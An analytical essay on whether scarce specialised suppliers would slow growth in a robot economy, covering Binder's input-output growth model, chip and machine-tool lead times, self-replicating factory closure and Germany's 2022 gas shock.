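By 2024 several makers of car chips were cutting production because their customers had too much stock. The US Bureau of Industry and Security reports that Chinese companies were meanwhile expanding production of older kinds of chip with state support. Several American suppliers said this was starting to push prices down. That pressure makes another privately funded plant for such chips a risky investment. The renewed shortage of Nexperia's chips in 2026 suggests that the earlier investment left little lasting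 spare capacity.

An earlier glut may have slowed the response to Covid-19. After the 2009–10 flu pandemic, some governments withdrew funding and left vaccine companies with costs they couldn't recover. Bown and Bollyky suggest that this made some companies less willing to invest in 2020. The evidence is thin because nobody can observe what those companies would otherwise have done, but American toolmakers showed the same reluctance to invest after the First World War.

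### Delays that money could remove

Doubt about demand seems to have delayed upstream suppliers more than a lack of money did. The US government gave two suppliers of bags, filters and similar production inputs a total of about $44 million, compared with more than $1 billion for each of six vaccine developers. Bown thinks the support for suppliers was probably too small. Priority contracts also barred suppliers from charging more for urgent orders, which gave them less reason to expand. A promise to buy bags for several years might have done more to expand supply than priority contracts did.

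Regulatory approval delayed ventilators far less than usual because regulators accepted more risk and worked faster. Workers were harder to find quickly for jobs that needed special training. The National Academies warn that a shortage of trained workers can limit how much vaccine manufacturers make in a pandemic. Robots that could do this work would remove that constraint, but a standard sterility test would still take 14 days because any microbes in the sample need time to grow.

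Such fixed process times explain days or months of delay, but seldom years. Construction of the Kumamoto plant began five months after the announcement and took about 20 months. Fitting out the plant, qualifying it and bringing it into volume production took about 12 more. If TSMC had started at once and built twice as fast, it could have reached volume production in about 22 months, provided the equipment arrived in time. To go much faster, it would have had to shorten the last 12 months, when engineers install hundreds of machines and run wafers through them for months at a time to find what needs adjusting.

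## How growth models treat supply chains

Records from wars and the pandemic show how fast single industries have expanded, but not how fast an economy could grow if every industry expanded at once. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates this by putting every industry's purchases into one calculation. The estimate, a doubling about once a year, depends heavily on how the calculation represents suppliers. The calculation includes purchases at every stage of production, but it treats all products within a sector as interchangeable, so no supplier is unique.

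### From purchase tables to a growth rate

In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output and all sectors grow at the same rate. This is called the von Neumann growth rate.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Making a dollar's worth of machines takes 40 cents of steel. For each dollar of yearly output, a steelworks needs $2.50 worth of machines and a machine factory needs $1 worth. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

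To make $1 of machines a year, the economy needs $1 worth of machines in the machine factory and another $1 worth in the steelworks that supplies it (0.4 × $2.50). That is $2 of machines for each dollar made in a year, so new machines add 50 percent to the stock annually. Subtracting 10 percent for wear leaves growth of 0.4 a year, which doubles output in about 1.7 years. The economy also needs the right mix, with 40 cents of steel for every dollar of machines. If it starts with too many steelworks and too few machine factories, it has to correct that first.

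*The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same for 398 sectors, using US data for 2017. The data go into three large tables, or matrices. The input matrix, A, gives the dollars of each commodity that a sector uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. The capital matrix, B, gives the equipment and buildings that a sector has to own per dollar of yearly output. The depreciation matrix, D, gives the amount of each that wears out in a year. If x is the list of all sectors' outputs and nobody consumes anything, then

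x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The left side is everything the economy makes. The right side is where it goes: into inputs, replacements for worn-out capital, and the new capital needed to grow at rate g. Rearranging gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is now the output it would take to build the economy's entire stock of capital from scratch. In the fastest-growing mix, this is a fixed multiple of yearly output in every sector. Mathematicians call the multiple an eigenvalue. A theorem about matrices without negative entries guarantees that the largest eigenvalue belongs to a mix in which every sector produces something, and the growth rate is one divided by that eigenvalue. In the example with steel and machines it is 2.5 years. For the United States at present working hours, and with free labour, it is about 1.6 years, so the growth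 rate is 0.61 a year.

In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. These shares are rough because prices would change along the way. At these shares, an economy of today's size would make about 16 times as much machinery as it does now. Makers of bearings, ball screws and spindles might have to double their output four times before the economy as a whole had grown at all.

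### Robots, working hours and delays

Binder then adds two sectors to replace human workers. The first makes robot bodies at $30,000 each. A body that works nearly all the time replaces about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each, so replacing a dollar of yearly manual labour takes about ten cents' worth of robot. The second runs data centres, which do the computing for the robots and replace office workers. A server, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers.

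The model treats the inputs to a robot body as a blend of what four existing industries buy, weighted 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment. It has no parts list for a robot, so strain wave gears and roller screws have no separate entries.

Longer working hours speed up growth because a plant that makes twice as much with the same machines needs half as much capital per dollar of output. "Emergency" utilization means running around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. The theoretical maximum is 168 hours a week with no stops.

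Delays slow growth because builders have to start now on the factories a larger economy will need later. If capital takes T years to arrive, an economy growing at rate g has to commit exp(g·T) times as much of it as it would without the delay. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders use materials gradually, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction.

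The table shows the annual growth rate as Binder adds each cost to those above it. The figures include a May 2026 revision that made the assumptions about robots and computing more realistic and lowered growth moderately.

| Costs included | Current hours | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
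| Delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With everything except consumption included, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilization and in nine months at the maximum. Binder expects a robot economy's doubling time to fall between the two. The last row uses a standard economic model of how people divide income between saving and spending, which gives a doubling time of 2.2 years at emergency utilization.

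The cost of robots makes surprisingly little difference to growth. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and workers took ten times as much computing to replace, growth at emergency utilization would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. Energy may matter more. The third row of the table doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling, but an economy that gave up fossil fuels entirely would grow more slowly than that row shows. With solar power and four hours of battery storage at projected 2030 costs, growth before delays is 0.45 at emergency utilization, compared with 0.70 in the table.

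### A rougher way to reach one year

Forethought's estimate, by Davidson and Hadshar, rests on two much simpler calculations. One compares the capital US manufacturers owned in 2022 with the value they added that year. The capital was worth about 2.1 times as much, so if all the value added went into new factories, capital would double in about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing capital, and robots would reduce that cost without eliminating it. Complex factories often take more than a year to build. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI could halve or quarter the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

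Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive as an average worker does the work of six people, worth about $240,000 a year at US wages. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this estimate to one to two years, mainly because building new factories costs far more than renting space in existing ones. They then halve it, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

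They are right to give the payback method less weight, because a robot earns a human wage only while machines and materials are idle for lack of workers. Once robots are plentiful, an extra robot adds little, and the supply of other machines determines how fast the economy grows. Binder calculates an even shorter payback of six weeks for a $30,000 robot, but uses it only to show that robot labour would be cheap, not to estimate growth.

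The two estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the factory calculation, and Davidson commented on Binder's work. Davidson and Hadshar's method is also less informative about supply chains, since it uses a single ratio for all manufacturing. However, they warn that growth could slow if one type of capital did not get cheaper as quickly as the rest and had no good substitute.

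Economists' models of automation are usually even more abstract. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production so that machines can copy themselves would sharply raise growth, but their result concerns the whole economy rather than particular inputs. Jones and Tonetti's model is more relevant to the worry about small inputs, because slow progress on a few tasks holds back the rest. They estimate that US private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. But this is evidence about tasks that machines cannot do. If robots can do every task, the remaining weak links are parts and equipment, which Jones and Tonetti do not measure.

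### What depth does in the model

Input-output models take account of suppliers at every tier. The total output needed to deliver a set of goods is a sum over the stages of production:

(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

The first term is the goods themselves, the second is their direct inputs, the third is the inputs to those inputs, and so on. For a bearing, the second term includes steel and the third includes the ore and electricity used to make the steel. Loops cause no difficulty, as with the output multiplier. The capital matrix then adds the equipment each stage needs, so the total includes the grinding wheel at the tenth tier and the kiln that fired it.

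In this model, a long supply chain is no worse than a short one if both need the same total capital. For example, ten steps that each need ten cents of equipment cost as much as one step that needs a dollar's worth.

The time each stage takes also matters. The first part of Binder's series ignores the time that materials spend in production, but the third part includes it and puts most manufacturing steps at one to three weeks. Suppose a chain has ten stages of three weeks each and the economy grows at a rate of 0.8 a year. By the time a product is finished, the economy is 1.6 times as large as when its raw materials entered the chain, so the first stage has to process enough material to supply that larger economy. This burden is modest, since a stage that early usually accounts for little of a product's cost.

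The standard input-output model leaves out the uniqueness of suppliers. Oosterhaven (2025) lists its assumptions, which include fixed ratios between inputs and a single uniform product for each sector. In the model, a machine builder short of steel therefore can't switch to aluminium, even where that would work, but a builder short of thread grinders can use any other machine tool, including a lathe. The model thus allows too little substitution between sectors and too much within them.

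The model also assumes complete closure, meaning that the economy makes all its own parts and materials. American firms import many of their robot gears and magnets, but the calculation assumes US factories could make them with the same equipment as other products in the same sector.

### Small inputs that arrive late

A small calculation can show how much a few slow suppliers would matter. Suppose an economy would grow at 0.8 a year if all its capital arrived at once, which is close to Binder's 0.79. Now let a share s of the capital arrive T years after the economy has committed the resources to make it. To grow at rate g, the economy has to add g times its present stock each year. It can make most of this when it needs it, but it has to start the slow items for the larger economy that will exist T years later. The two together can use no more than the economy has available:

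g(1 − s + s·exp(g·T)) = 0.8

| Share of capital that arrives late | Delay | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.80 | 10.4 months |
| 0.1 percent | 4 years | 0.78 | 10.6 months |
| 1 percent | 4 years | 0.69 | 12.0 months |
| 5 percent | 4 years | 0.56 | 14.8 months |
| 0.1 percent | 10 years | 0.59 | 14.1 months |

A four-year delay in supplying 0.1 percent of capital hardly slows growth. The economy has to order enough of these items for 23 times its present size, but they still require little investment. With a ten-year delay, the multiple is about 360, and the same 0.1 percent requires more than a third as much investment as everything else combined.

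The shares of different inputs add up, so fifty inputs that each make up 0.1 percent of capital and arrive four years late have the same effect as the 5 percent in the table. The growth rate would halve to 0.4 if a quarter of all capital arrived four years late, or if about 2 percent arrived ten years late.

A ten-year delay looks extreme. Makers of specialised materials, forgings and chips have mostly needed about two to four years to add capacity, and the longest waits, such as those for gas turbines, are mainly time spent in a queue. Queues need not get longer in steady growth, because capacity keeps pace with orders, so the third part of Binder's series counts a large transformer as three months of work and leaves out the years of waiting. That is right for steady growth, but not for an economy that starts with full order books.

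The calculation also assumes that suppliers build capacity years before it is needed. Few of the suppliers that faced shortages in the past would have risked building 23 times the capacity they needed at the time. If suppliers plan for less, the input runs short even though the economy had the resources to make enough of it.

### The years before growth is steady

Elliott and Jackson (2024), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, explain why a cheap input can matter much more in the short run than in the long run. In their model, the immediate loss from a shortage depends on the value of all the final goods whose supply chains include the missing input. The long-run loss depends only on the input's cost, because firms have time to make more of it. The paper's 2023 version quotes the economist Larry Summers on electricity, which was about 4 percent of the economy.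 Judged by cost alone, losing 80 percent of it would reduce output by at most about 3 percent, but without electricity there would hardly be an economy.

The same difference separates the transition, the period in which an economy shifts from its present mix of industries to the mix that grows fastest, from the steady growth that follows. In steady growth the late items are already on their way, in the right quantities. At the start nobody has ordered them, and the economy has to manage with existing capacity. If the input has H-fold headroom and new capacity takes T years, then

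length of the stall = T − ln(H)/g

With fourfold headroom and growth of 0.8 a year, demand reaches the input's capacity after 1.7 years. If new capacity arrives after four years, output stays flat for the remaining 2.3. Avoiding the stall would require about 25-fold headroom. The stall need not happen again if suppliers use the four years to build enough capacity for the larger economy, and growth then resumes at nearly its former rate. The shortage therefore delays growth once, by about two years, which matters greatly for the first few doublings but very little for the tenth.

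The second part of Binder's series models the transition with 71 sectors. An imagined planner decides how much to invest in each sector, while people's consumption stays at its present level. No sector can produce more than its installed capacity allows. In this model, machinery and metals double within months because they start tiny compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy grows most slowly of the important sectors because it is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand.

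Energy output doubles after 2.4 years if all plants run around the clock and new capital starts producing immediately. With realistic construction delays, the first doubling takes about four years and the second about two more. Robots increase from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years. Tearing down unneeded buildings and reusing their parts saves a few months at most, because most existing capital is still serving people and most of the surplus is in things like housing that can't be used to make machines.

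Hidden suppliers could matter most in those first months, when machinery is growing fastest. With only 71 sectors, the model treats all machinery as one product, so a factory that makes combine harvesters can start making thread grinders without any adjustment. US machine-tool makers took about 13 months to double their output in the Second World War, even with government support and much idle capacity. At that pace, four doublings of machinery would take more than four years. Energy could double before machinery had grown that much, but the comparison suggests that growth in Binder's first few years is too fast.

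A simpler model from the same part of the series shows that a weak start would not be ruinous. The old economy gives a share f of its yearly output to build up a robot sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If capital is worth v years of output, the robot sector equals the old economy after

years = ln(1 + g·v/f) ÷ g

If g is 0.6, v is 3 and the old economy contributes 13 percent of its output, this takes 4.5 years. If shortages let it contribute only a tenth as much, this takes 8.2 years. A tenfold cut in early supplies therefore adds less than four years, because the robot sector soon makes far more for itself than the old economy could supply.

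### The dispute over chips

A commenter on the first part of the series thought that advanced chips were the most likely bottleneck, because their production might be hard to double every year. Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of capital to hold back an economy organised for growth, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry in advance.

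The figures support this reply for steady growth. Data centres account for only 0.5 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix. If chips and the equipment to make them were 1 percent of capital and arrived four years late, the late-input formula implies that growth would fall from 0.80 to 0.69 a year. The economy would then take 12 months to double instead of a little over 10.

The reader was not persuaded, arguing that chipmaking is so complex that extra spending might not speed it up enough, and that the shortage might appear around the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder distinguishes between how fast an economy could grow from today's starting point and how fast it could grow once it had the right mix of industries. The first part of the series calculates only the growth rate with the right mix, while the reader's concern is mostly about growth from today's starting point,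 so Binder and the reader could each be right about a different period.

There is good evidence that chip production is hard to expand from today's starting point. TSMC's cloud customers have told the company that its chips are their bottleneck, ahead of electricity and cooling, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million. Engineers also have to run real wafers to find out why some chips fail, because thousands of process steps interact in ways nobody fully understands.

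These facts would slow the start more than the later growth. ASML is the only maker today, but nothing prevents it from building more plants, and the formula already includes delays like the time needed for test wafers. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect a shortage of skilled people to limit chip output over the decade to 2034, though they still think a significant expansion is plausible. Robots and AI that could do all the work would remove this shortage.

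The larger uncertainty is how much computing it takes to replace a worker. At 130 workers per server of eight chips, replacing 100 million workers would take about six million AI chips, probably fewer than data centres already hold. Existing chips would then be enough for the early years, if their owners gave up other uses. But the figure of 130 workers per server depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If each worker took a hundred times as much computing, the same workforce would need some 600 million chips, and fears that chips will limit growth would be much more reasonable. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but doesn't expect them to stay that high for long.

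### Fixed recipes and faster ones

Holding every industry to its 2017 methods probably makes Binder's steady growth rate too low. Firms chose those methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low, and firms in a robot economy would choose differently. The third part of the series estimates the effect of several changes that need no new technology.

Firms could leave out offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, which exist only because people work there. They could run average factories more like the best ones. They could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold during a machine's 30-year life, so most of that durability would be wasted. Firms could also use more robot labour and less machinery. Together these changes raise growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year at emergency utilization.

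Older production methods could raise growth further in an economy with cheap labour, because they used more labour and less equipment per unit of output. When Binder makes methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 available in the model and adds most of the other changes, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year. Binder's central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

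The evidence for some of these gains is weak. For example, the limits on how far firms could cut the cost of each type of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. Old methods would also need machinery that few factories still make. The growth model includes the cost of making that machinery, but not the time needed to revive its suppliers.

Specialised suppliers matter more at these higher growth rates. If an economy could otherwise grow at 1.6 a year, a four-year delay for 0.1 percent of its capital would lower growth by 17 percent, to 1.33. The same delay would lower growth by only about 2 percent in an economy that could otherwise grow at 0.8 a year. Reaching Binder's faster rates would therefore require suppliers to shorten their longest delays as well as change their methods.

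### Why finer tables don't settle the matter

Binder found that more detailed tables give faster growth, the opposite of what might be expected if broad sectors hid bottlenecks. With free labour and current working hours, the US economy grows at 0.54 a year in a table with 45 sectors, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398.

According to Binder, this happens because broad sectors average together products that need very different amounts of capital. Suppose a sector contains two industries of equal size, one needing $1 of capital per dollar of yearly output and the other $3, for an average of $2. If a fast-growing economy buys mainly from the first industry, the coarse table overstates its capital needs nearly twofold. If it buys mainly from the second, the table understates them, so the result depends on which products share a sector.

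The comparison is also weaker than the number of sectors suggests, because the US data on how much capital each industry owns, which affect growth most, cover only about 70 industries. Each of the 398 sectors gets the figure for the broader industry it belongs to, so a maker of machine tools appears to need as much capital per dollar of output as the average maker of machinery. The 45-sector table uses a different source for capital, and this may explain part of its gap. Differences between countries are larger than that gap. In the 45-sector tables, growth ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, even after Binder sets aside Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data.

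Machine tools show how unrealistic such figures can be. The fourth part of the series calculates how long each sector takes to make enough of its own product to replace what is tied up in making it, including at its suppliers. For machine tools, this takes 0.079 years, or about four weeks. If all other inputs were unlimited, the stock of machine tools could then double in about 20 days. A rough count of machining hours gave about five months, even on favourable assumptions. The gap is likely due in part to machine-tool builders and their suppliers owning more machine tools than the industry averages imply.

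Better capital data would improve the estimate of steady growth but might still not reveal a bottleneck. Even if flexible bearings had their own sector, the steady-growth calculation would start with enough bearing plants for every other sector, so bearings would appear as a small cost with a delay and barely change the result. Their scarcity would show up only in a model of the transition that began with the actual number of plants. Binder used 71 sectors for the transition because solving the problem with 398 was too slow, so the series has less detail where detail matters most. The Hungarian study of pandemic losses also suggests that detail matters, since it found that industry averages hid much of the damage, though it measured shocks rather than growth.

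In the fourth part, Binder accepts that robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels or steel, and that they could hold growth back more than energy does. The series doesn't estimate how much more, because it is harder to work out from first principles how fast such products could be made.

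## Whether a robot economy must copy the whole web of suppliers

Engineers who design self-copying factories use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts and materials that a production system can make for itself. They call the parts it has to import "vitamin parts" and treat complete closure as a goal, whereas Binder's growth model assumes it. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that people also reproduce without complete closure, since they need vitamin C from food, while most other vertebrates make their own.

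### Closing one gap and opening another

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" factory with its own mining robots, chemical plant, workshops and solar panels. In Freitas and Zachary (1981), the factory takes a year to make 100 tons of its own components.

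To copy itself, the factory must be able to make every part it contains, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. Suppose it contains 400 bearings and one grinder. The grinder may be able to finish every size of bearing, but if its wheels wear out after 300 bearings, the copy will be 100 short. If the wheels last but the grinder needs two years to finish 400 bearings, the factory can't copy itself in one year.

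Designers fill such gaps by adding machines, and each new machine can open gaps of its own. More grinding wheels require a press and a kiln, and the kiln needs heat-resistant bricks. Freitas and Zachary give a condition for this process to end. If each part on the list requires, on average, k new parts that are not yet on it, then

final number of parts = initial number ÷ (1 − k)

If making each item on a parts list requires an average of k items that are not yet on the list, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 items when k is 0.5 and to 10,000 when k is 0.9. If k stays at 1 or more, the list never ends. In practice k should fall as the list gets longer, because new machines mostly use motors, bearings and steel that are already on it.

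The list must end somewhere, because the world's factories already make all the world's machines. But the NASA group did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. Freitas and Merkle give Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit as an early example of nearly complete closure, because it took in iron ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars. The example is weaker than it looks, because Ford's Brazilian plantations never supplied much rubber, and a factory that makes every part of a car doesn't necessarily make its own machine tools.

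### What the 90 to 96 percent estimates covered

The NASA group cited three studies from 1979 and 1980 that put closure at 90 to 96 percent. These studies covered factories that would use lunar material to make other products, such as solar cells, rather than copies of themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 percent would include microelectronics, precision instruments and ball bearings, which are light but hard to make, so the 90 to 96 percent excludes much of the equipment that makes supply chains deep.

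The group also calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain each chemical element:

soil per kilogram of machine = element's share of the machine ÷ (its share of the soil × fraction recovered)

Lunar soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper, so a factory using it would need about 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of a machine that is 1 percent copper. A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, while one designed around 18 elements would need 45. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less would provide more than 90 percent of the machine's mass, so most of the soil would be processed to obtain the last few percent.

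That difficulty is largely specific to the Moon. On Earth, about two kilograms of ore with 0.5 percent copper would supply the copper for the same machine. Missing machines and skills are a bigger obstacle to closure on Earth than missing elements.

### How many doublings imports can support

At 96 percent closure by mass, each kilogram of imports supports 25 kilograms of new machinery. This is a large saving when the imports travel by rocket, but imports still have to grow as fast as the factory does. If the outside supply of vitamin parts is fixed, then

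maximum output = yearly supply of vitamin parts ÷ (1 − closure)

The table is for an economy that starts by making a million tonnes of machinery a year and can import up to a million tonnes of vitamin parts a year.

| Closure by mass | Maximum output, million tonnes a year | Doublings before imports run short |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 | 3.3 |
| 96 percent | 25 | 4.6 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 6.6 |
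| 99.9 percent | 1,000 | 10 |

Raising closure from 96 to 99 percent allows two more doublings. Once imports run short, the economy can grow only as fast as its foreign suppliers do, unless it makes more of the parts itself.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry that supplies more of its own needs as it grows. The first shipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three robots. Electronics, all from Earth, make up about 5 percent of that mass. Later generations of equipment make 90, 95, 99 and finally 100 percent of their own electronics.

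In the faster version of the model, the industry grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes after importing a total of 41 tonnes. If electronics still made up 5 percent of its mass and all came from Earth, 2,000 tonnes of them would have to be imported, almost 50 times the model's total. Metzger and colleagues found that importing just the chips would become too expensive within a few decades. The model is a spreadsheet with assumed production rates, so it doesn't show that such an industry would work, but it shows why a small imported share can't stay the same for long.

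### A machine shop in a box

The engineer Carl Feynman proposed a much smaller system in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). His "Autofac" is a metal box a metre across that weighs 50 kilograms and contains a small robot, a lathe, a milling machine, a grinder and other tools. It would take in steel castings and other supplies and build another Autofac in about five weeks.

Feynman estimates that a machinist would need a year to build the contents of another machine shop. Tools a fifth of the normal size can do the same job five times as fast. A robot that never rests would cut the time by another factor of four, but its clumsiness would double it, so the robot would need 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or a tenth of a year.

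Feynman estimates that the materials an Autofac needs are, by weight, 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including wire, grinding wheels and electronics. That last 2 percent comes in a one-kilogram "starter pack". Feynman imagines placing one Autofac on Baffin Island in Arctic Canada and having a billion after three years. The Autofacs would build their own wind turbines and steel mills, but the outside world would have to send a billion starter packs.

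Half of those packs would have to arrive in the last five weeks, at about 14 million a day. Their makers would have to double output every five weeks for three years. China's mask makers grew faster than that in 2020, but they doubled output only about three times before they ran short of filter fabric.

Measuring imports by weight also understates how much of the work happens outside the Autofac. Suppose a finished Autofac is worth $10,000 and its starter pack, which is 2 percent of its mass, costs $2,000. Closure is then 98 percent by mass but only 80 percent by value. A kilogram of imports supports 50 kilograms of Autofac, but a dollar of imports supports only $5 worth. One commenter on Feynman's post argued for measuring effort by sale value or number of workers, and Feynman agreed that the starter pack is worth far more per kilogram than steel. Another doubted the 2 percent figure because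 Feynman had scaled it from the US economy, which depends on China and Taiwan for electronics.

Closure by mass is the right measure for estimating freight, and closure by value shows roughly how much outside production the system needs. Neither measure shows whether a part has only one supplier.

A commenter who had worked on automated machining estimated that designing a system to make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers. Making everything needed to build and run such a system would take much more work, because it would also require circuit boards, plastics, lubricants, furnace linings and protective coatings, each with its own equipment. Even a die for drawing wire is hard to make on a lathe or milling machine and usually requires another process, such as cutting with electric sparks.

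### Everything is a few steps from steel

One view is that a robot economy would have to copy nearly the whole web of suppliers. Almost every product depends on steel, concrete, copper wire and electricity, directly or through a supplier two or three steps away, and the industries that make these staples depend on one another. A separate robot economy would have to make them about as cheaply as the rest of the world does, which takes industry on the scale of a large country's. At that scale it would contain most sectors of a normal economy, and any sector that did not speed up would slow the others.

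Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a share x of the work speeds up without limit and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the total can increase by at most

1 ÷ (1 − x)

If 95 percent of production could expand freely and every product needed the other 5 percent in fixed proportion, output could rise only 20-fold, or a little over four doublings. The arithmetic is the same as for vitamin parts, with the slow sectors in place of imports.

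In maps of firms, the average distance between two firms is only about three links, which supports the claim that the web is dense. But suppliers don't necessarily need what their customers make, so a robot economy has to copy only what lies upstream of robots, machines and power plants, not everything connected to them. It would need steelworks, for example, but not the piano factories that buy steel.

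### A core that buys the rest

Others expect a much smaller group of industries to grow on its own. An economy doesn't need ten times as much legal work, medical care or corn to make ten times as many machine tools. Robots don't eat, go to school or buy furniture. Mines, steelworks, power plants, wire mills, motor factories and machine-tool builders could sell mainly to one another, and sell some of their output outside the group to pay for chips and other things they can't make.

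The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for some sectors growing faster than others. Factories at first competed with farms for workers, but farm machinery then released workers, so food output did not have to rise as fast as factory output. The core of a robot economy could also be smaller than today's manufacturing sector, because most factories make goods for consumers. Binder's fastest-growing mix supports this, since it is weighted heavily towards construction, metals and machinery, though every sector still produces something.

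A core that starts small can keep buying the rest for a long time. Suppose it makes $20 billion worth of goods a year and spends 5 cents per dollar of output, or $1 billion, on outside goods. If the outside world could sell it $1 trillion worth a year, the core could grow a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. But some specialised parts may run short sooner. If outside suppliers can provide only eight times as many of a particular gear as the core buys at the start, the core has to start making that gear, or do without it, after three doublings.

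### Only the inputs that run short

A robot economy may only need to expand whichever inputs are limiting its growth at the time. The rest have spare capacity or substitutes, or products can be redesigned to use less of them. In the Second World War the United States dealt with one shortage after another and never had to expand every industry at the same rate. Olson also pointed out that users short of an input give up its least valuable uses first, which supports this view.

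This view fits the historical record best, but the record covers only a few doublings. Suppose a robot economy depends on 5,000 inputs, and a tenth of them run out of spare capacity with each doubling. Planners have to expand 500 inputs in the first doubling, and all 5,000 by the end of the tenth. If the economy doubles every year and a new plant takes two years to build, planners have to start two doublings ahead, so they are always working on about 1,000 shortages at once.

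Headroom therefore spreads the copying over many years but doesn't remove the need for it. The first few doublings depend mainly on the inputs with the least headroom, and outside purchases can cover many of the others. In the long run, the economy has to copy everything upstream of its own machines, except inputs its designs no longer need. That would still be much less than the whole web, because the economy can leave out most consumer goods and many near-duplicates, such as extra kinds of screw.

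### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is a test, because people made sharply different predictions beforehand. Russia had supplied about 55 percent of Germany's gas imports in 2021. Gas heated about half of German homes and supplied chemical plants whose products go into nearly everything. Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF, warned that a sudden stop could destroy the German economy.

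In March 2022 a group of economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann predicted that losing Russian energy would reduce Germany's yearly output by 0.5 to 3 percent. The German central bank put the loss at up to 5 percent. They disagreed mainly about how easily Germany could substitute for the lost energy. If gas is 1 percent of costs and 30 percent of it disappears, output falls by 30 percent when production requires inputs in fixed proportions. With an elasticity of substitution of just 0.1, the formula used earlier for the Japanese earthquake gives a loss of 2.3 percent.

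Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany from June 2022 and stopped flows through the main pipeline at the end of August. Germans used roughly 15 to 20 percent less gas than usual over the following winter. Germany's economic output still grew in 2022 and fell by less than 1 percent in 2023. Energy-intensive industries cut production by about a fifth during 2022, while total industrial production stayed roughly level. The damage did not spread far, partly because customers could import what German plants stopped making. BASF, for example, made less ammonia in Germany and bought more from other producers.

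Gas use was also more concentrated than the warnings implied. The Halle Institute for Economic Research found that 300 products accounted for almost 90 percent of German industry's gas consumption. Germany also added new supply quickly, opening its first floating terminal for liquefied gas at Wilhelmshaven in December, less than ten months after the government decided to build import terminals.

The outcome is strong evidence that not every industry stops when a widely used input runs short. It isn't a clean test of the prediction, because Bachmann's group had considered an immediate stop in spring, while Germany had several more months to fill its gas stores and then a mild winter. Gas is also a standard product with many sellers, unlike a flexible bearing or a chip made for one factory's process.

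Germany could also draw on the rest of the world. Its buyers outbid poorer countries such as Pakistan, which struggled to obtain liquefied gas. A robot economy could do the same if it were a small part of the world economy, but not if it made up most of it.

### What simpler machines cost

An economy that can't get a part can often build a machine without it, though the machine won't perform as well. The commenter with machining experience suggested driving machine tools and robots with pressurised oil. Hydraulic cylinders would replace ball screws and joint gears, and a film of oil would replace rolling bearings. One large pump could serve many machines. This design wastes energy, but it avoids several of the parts that would run short first.

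Using fewer alloys makes parts heavier. The twisting force that a solid shaft can carry is proportional to the strength of its steel and the cube of its diameter. If the only available steel is half as strong, the shaft has to be 26 percent thicker, which makes it 59 percent heavier.

Simpler cutting tools are slower. Tungsten carbide tools cut steel roughly four times as fast as tools made of high-speed steel, the older material. If cutting takes half of a lathe's working time and loading and measuring take the rest, switching to high-speed steel makes each job take 2.5 times as long (0.5 + 0.5 × 4). The factory then needs 2.5 times as many lathes for the same output, but not more of everything else.

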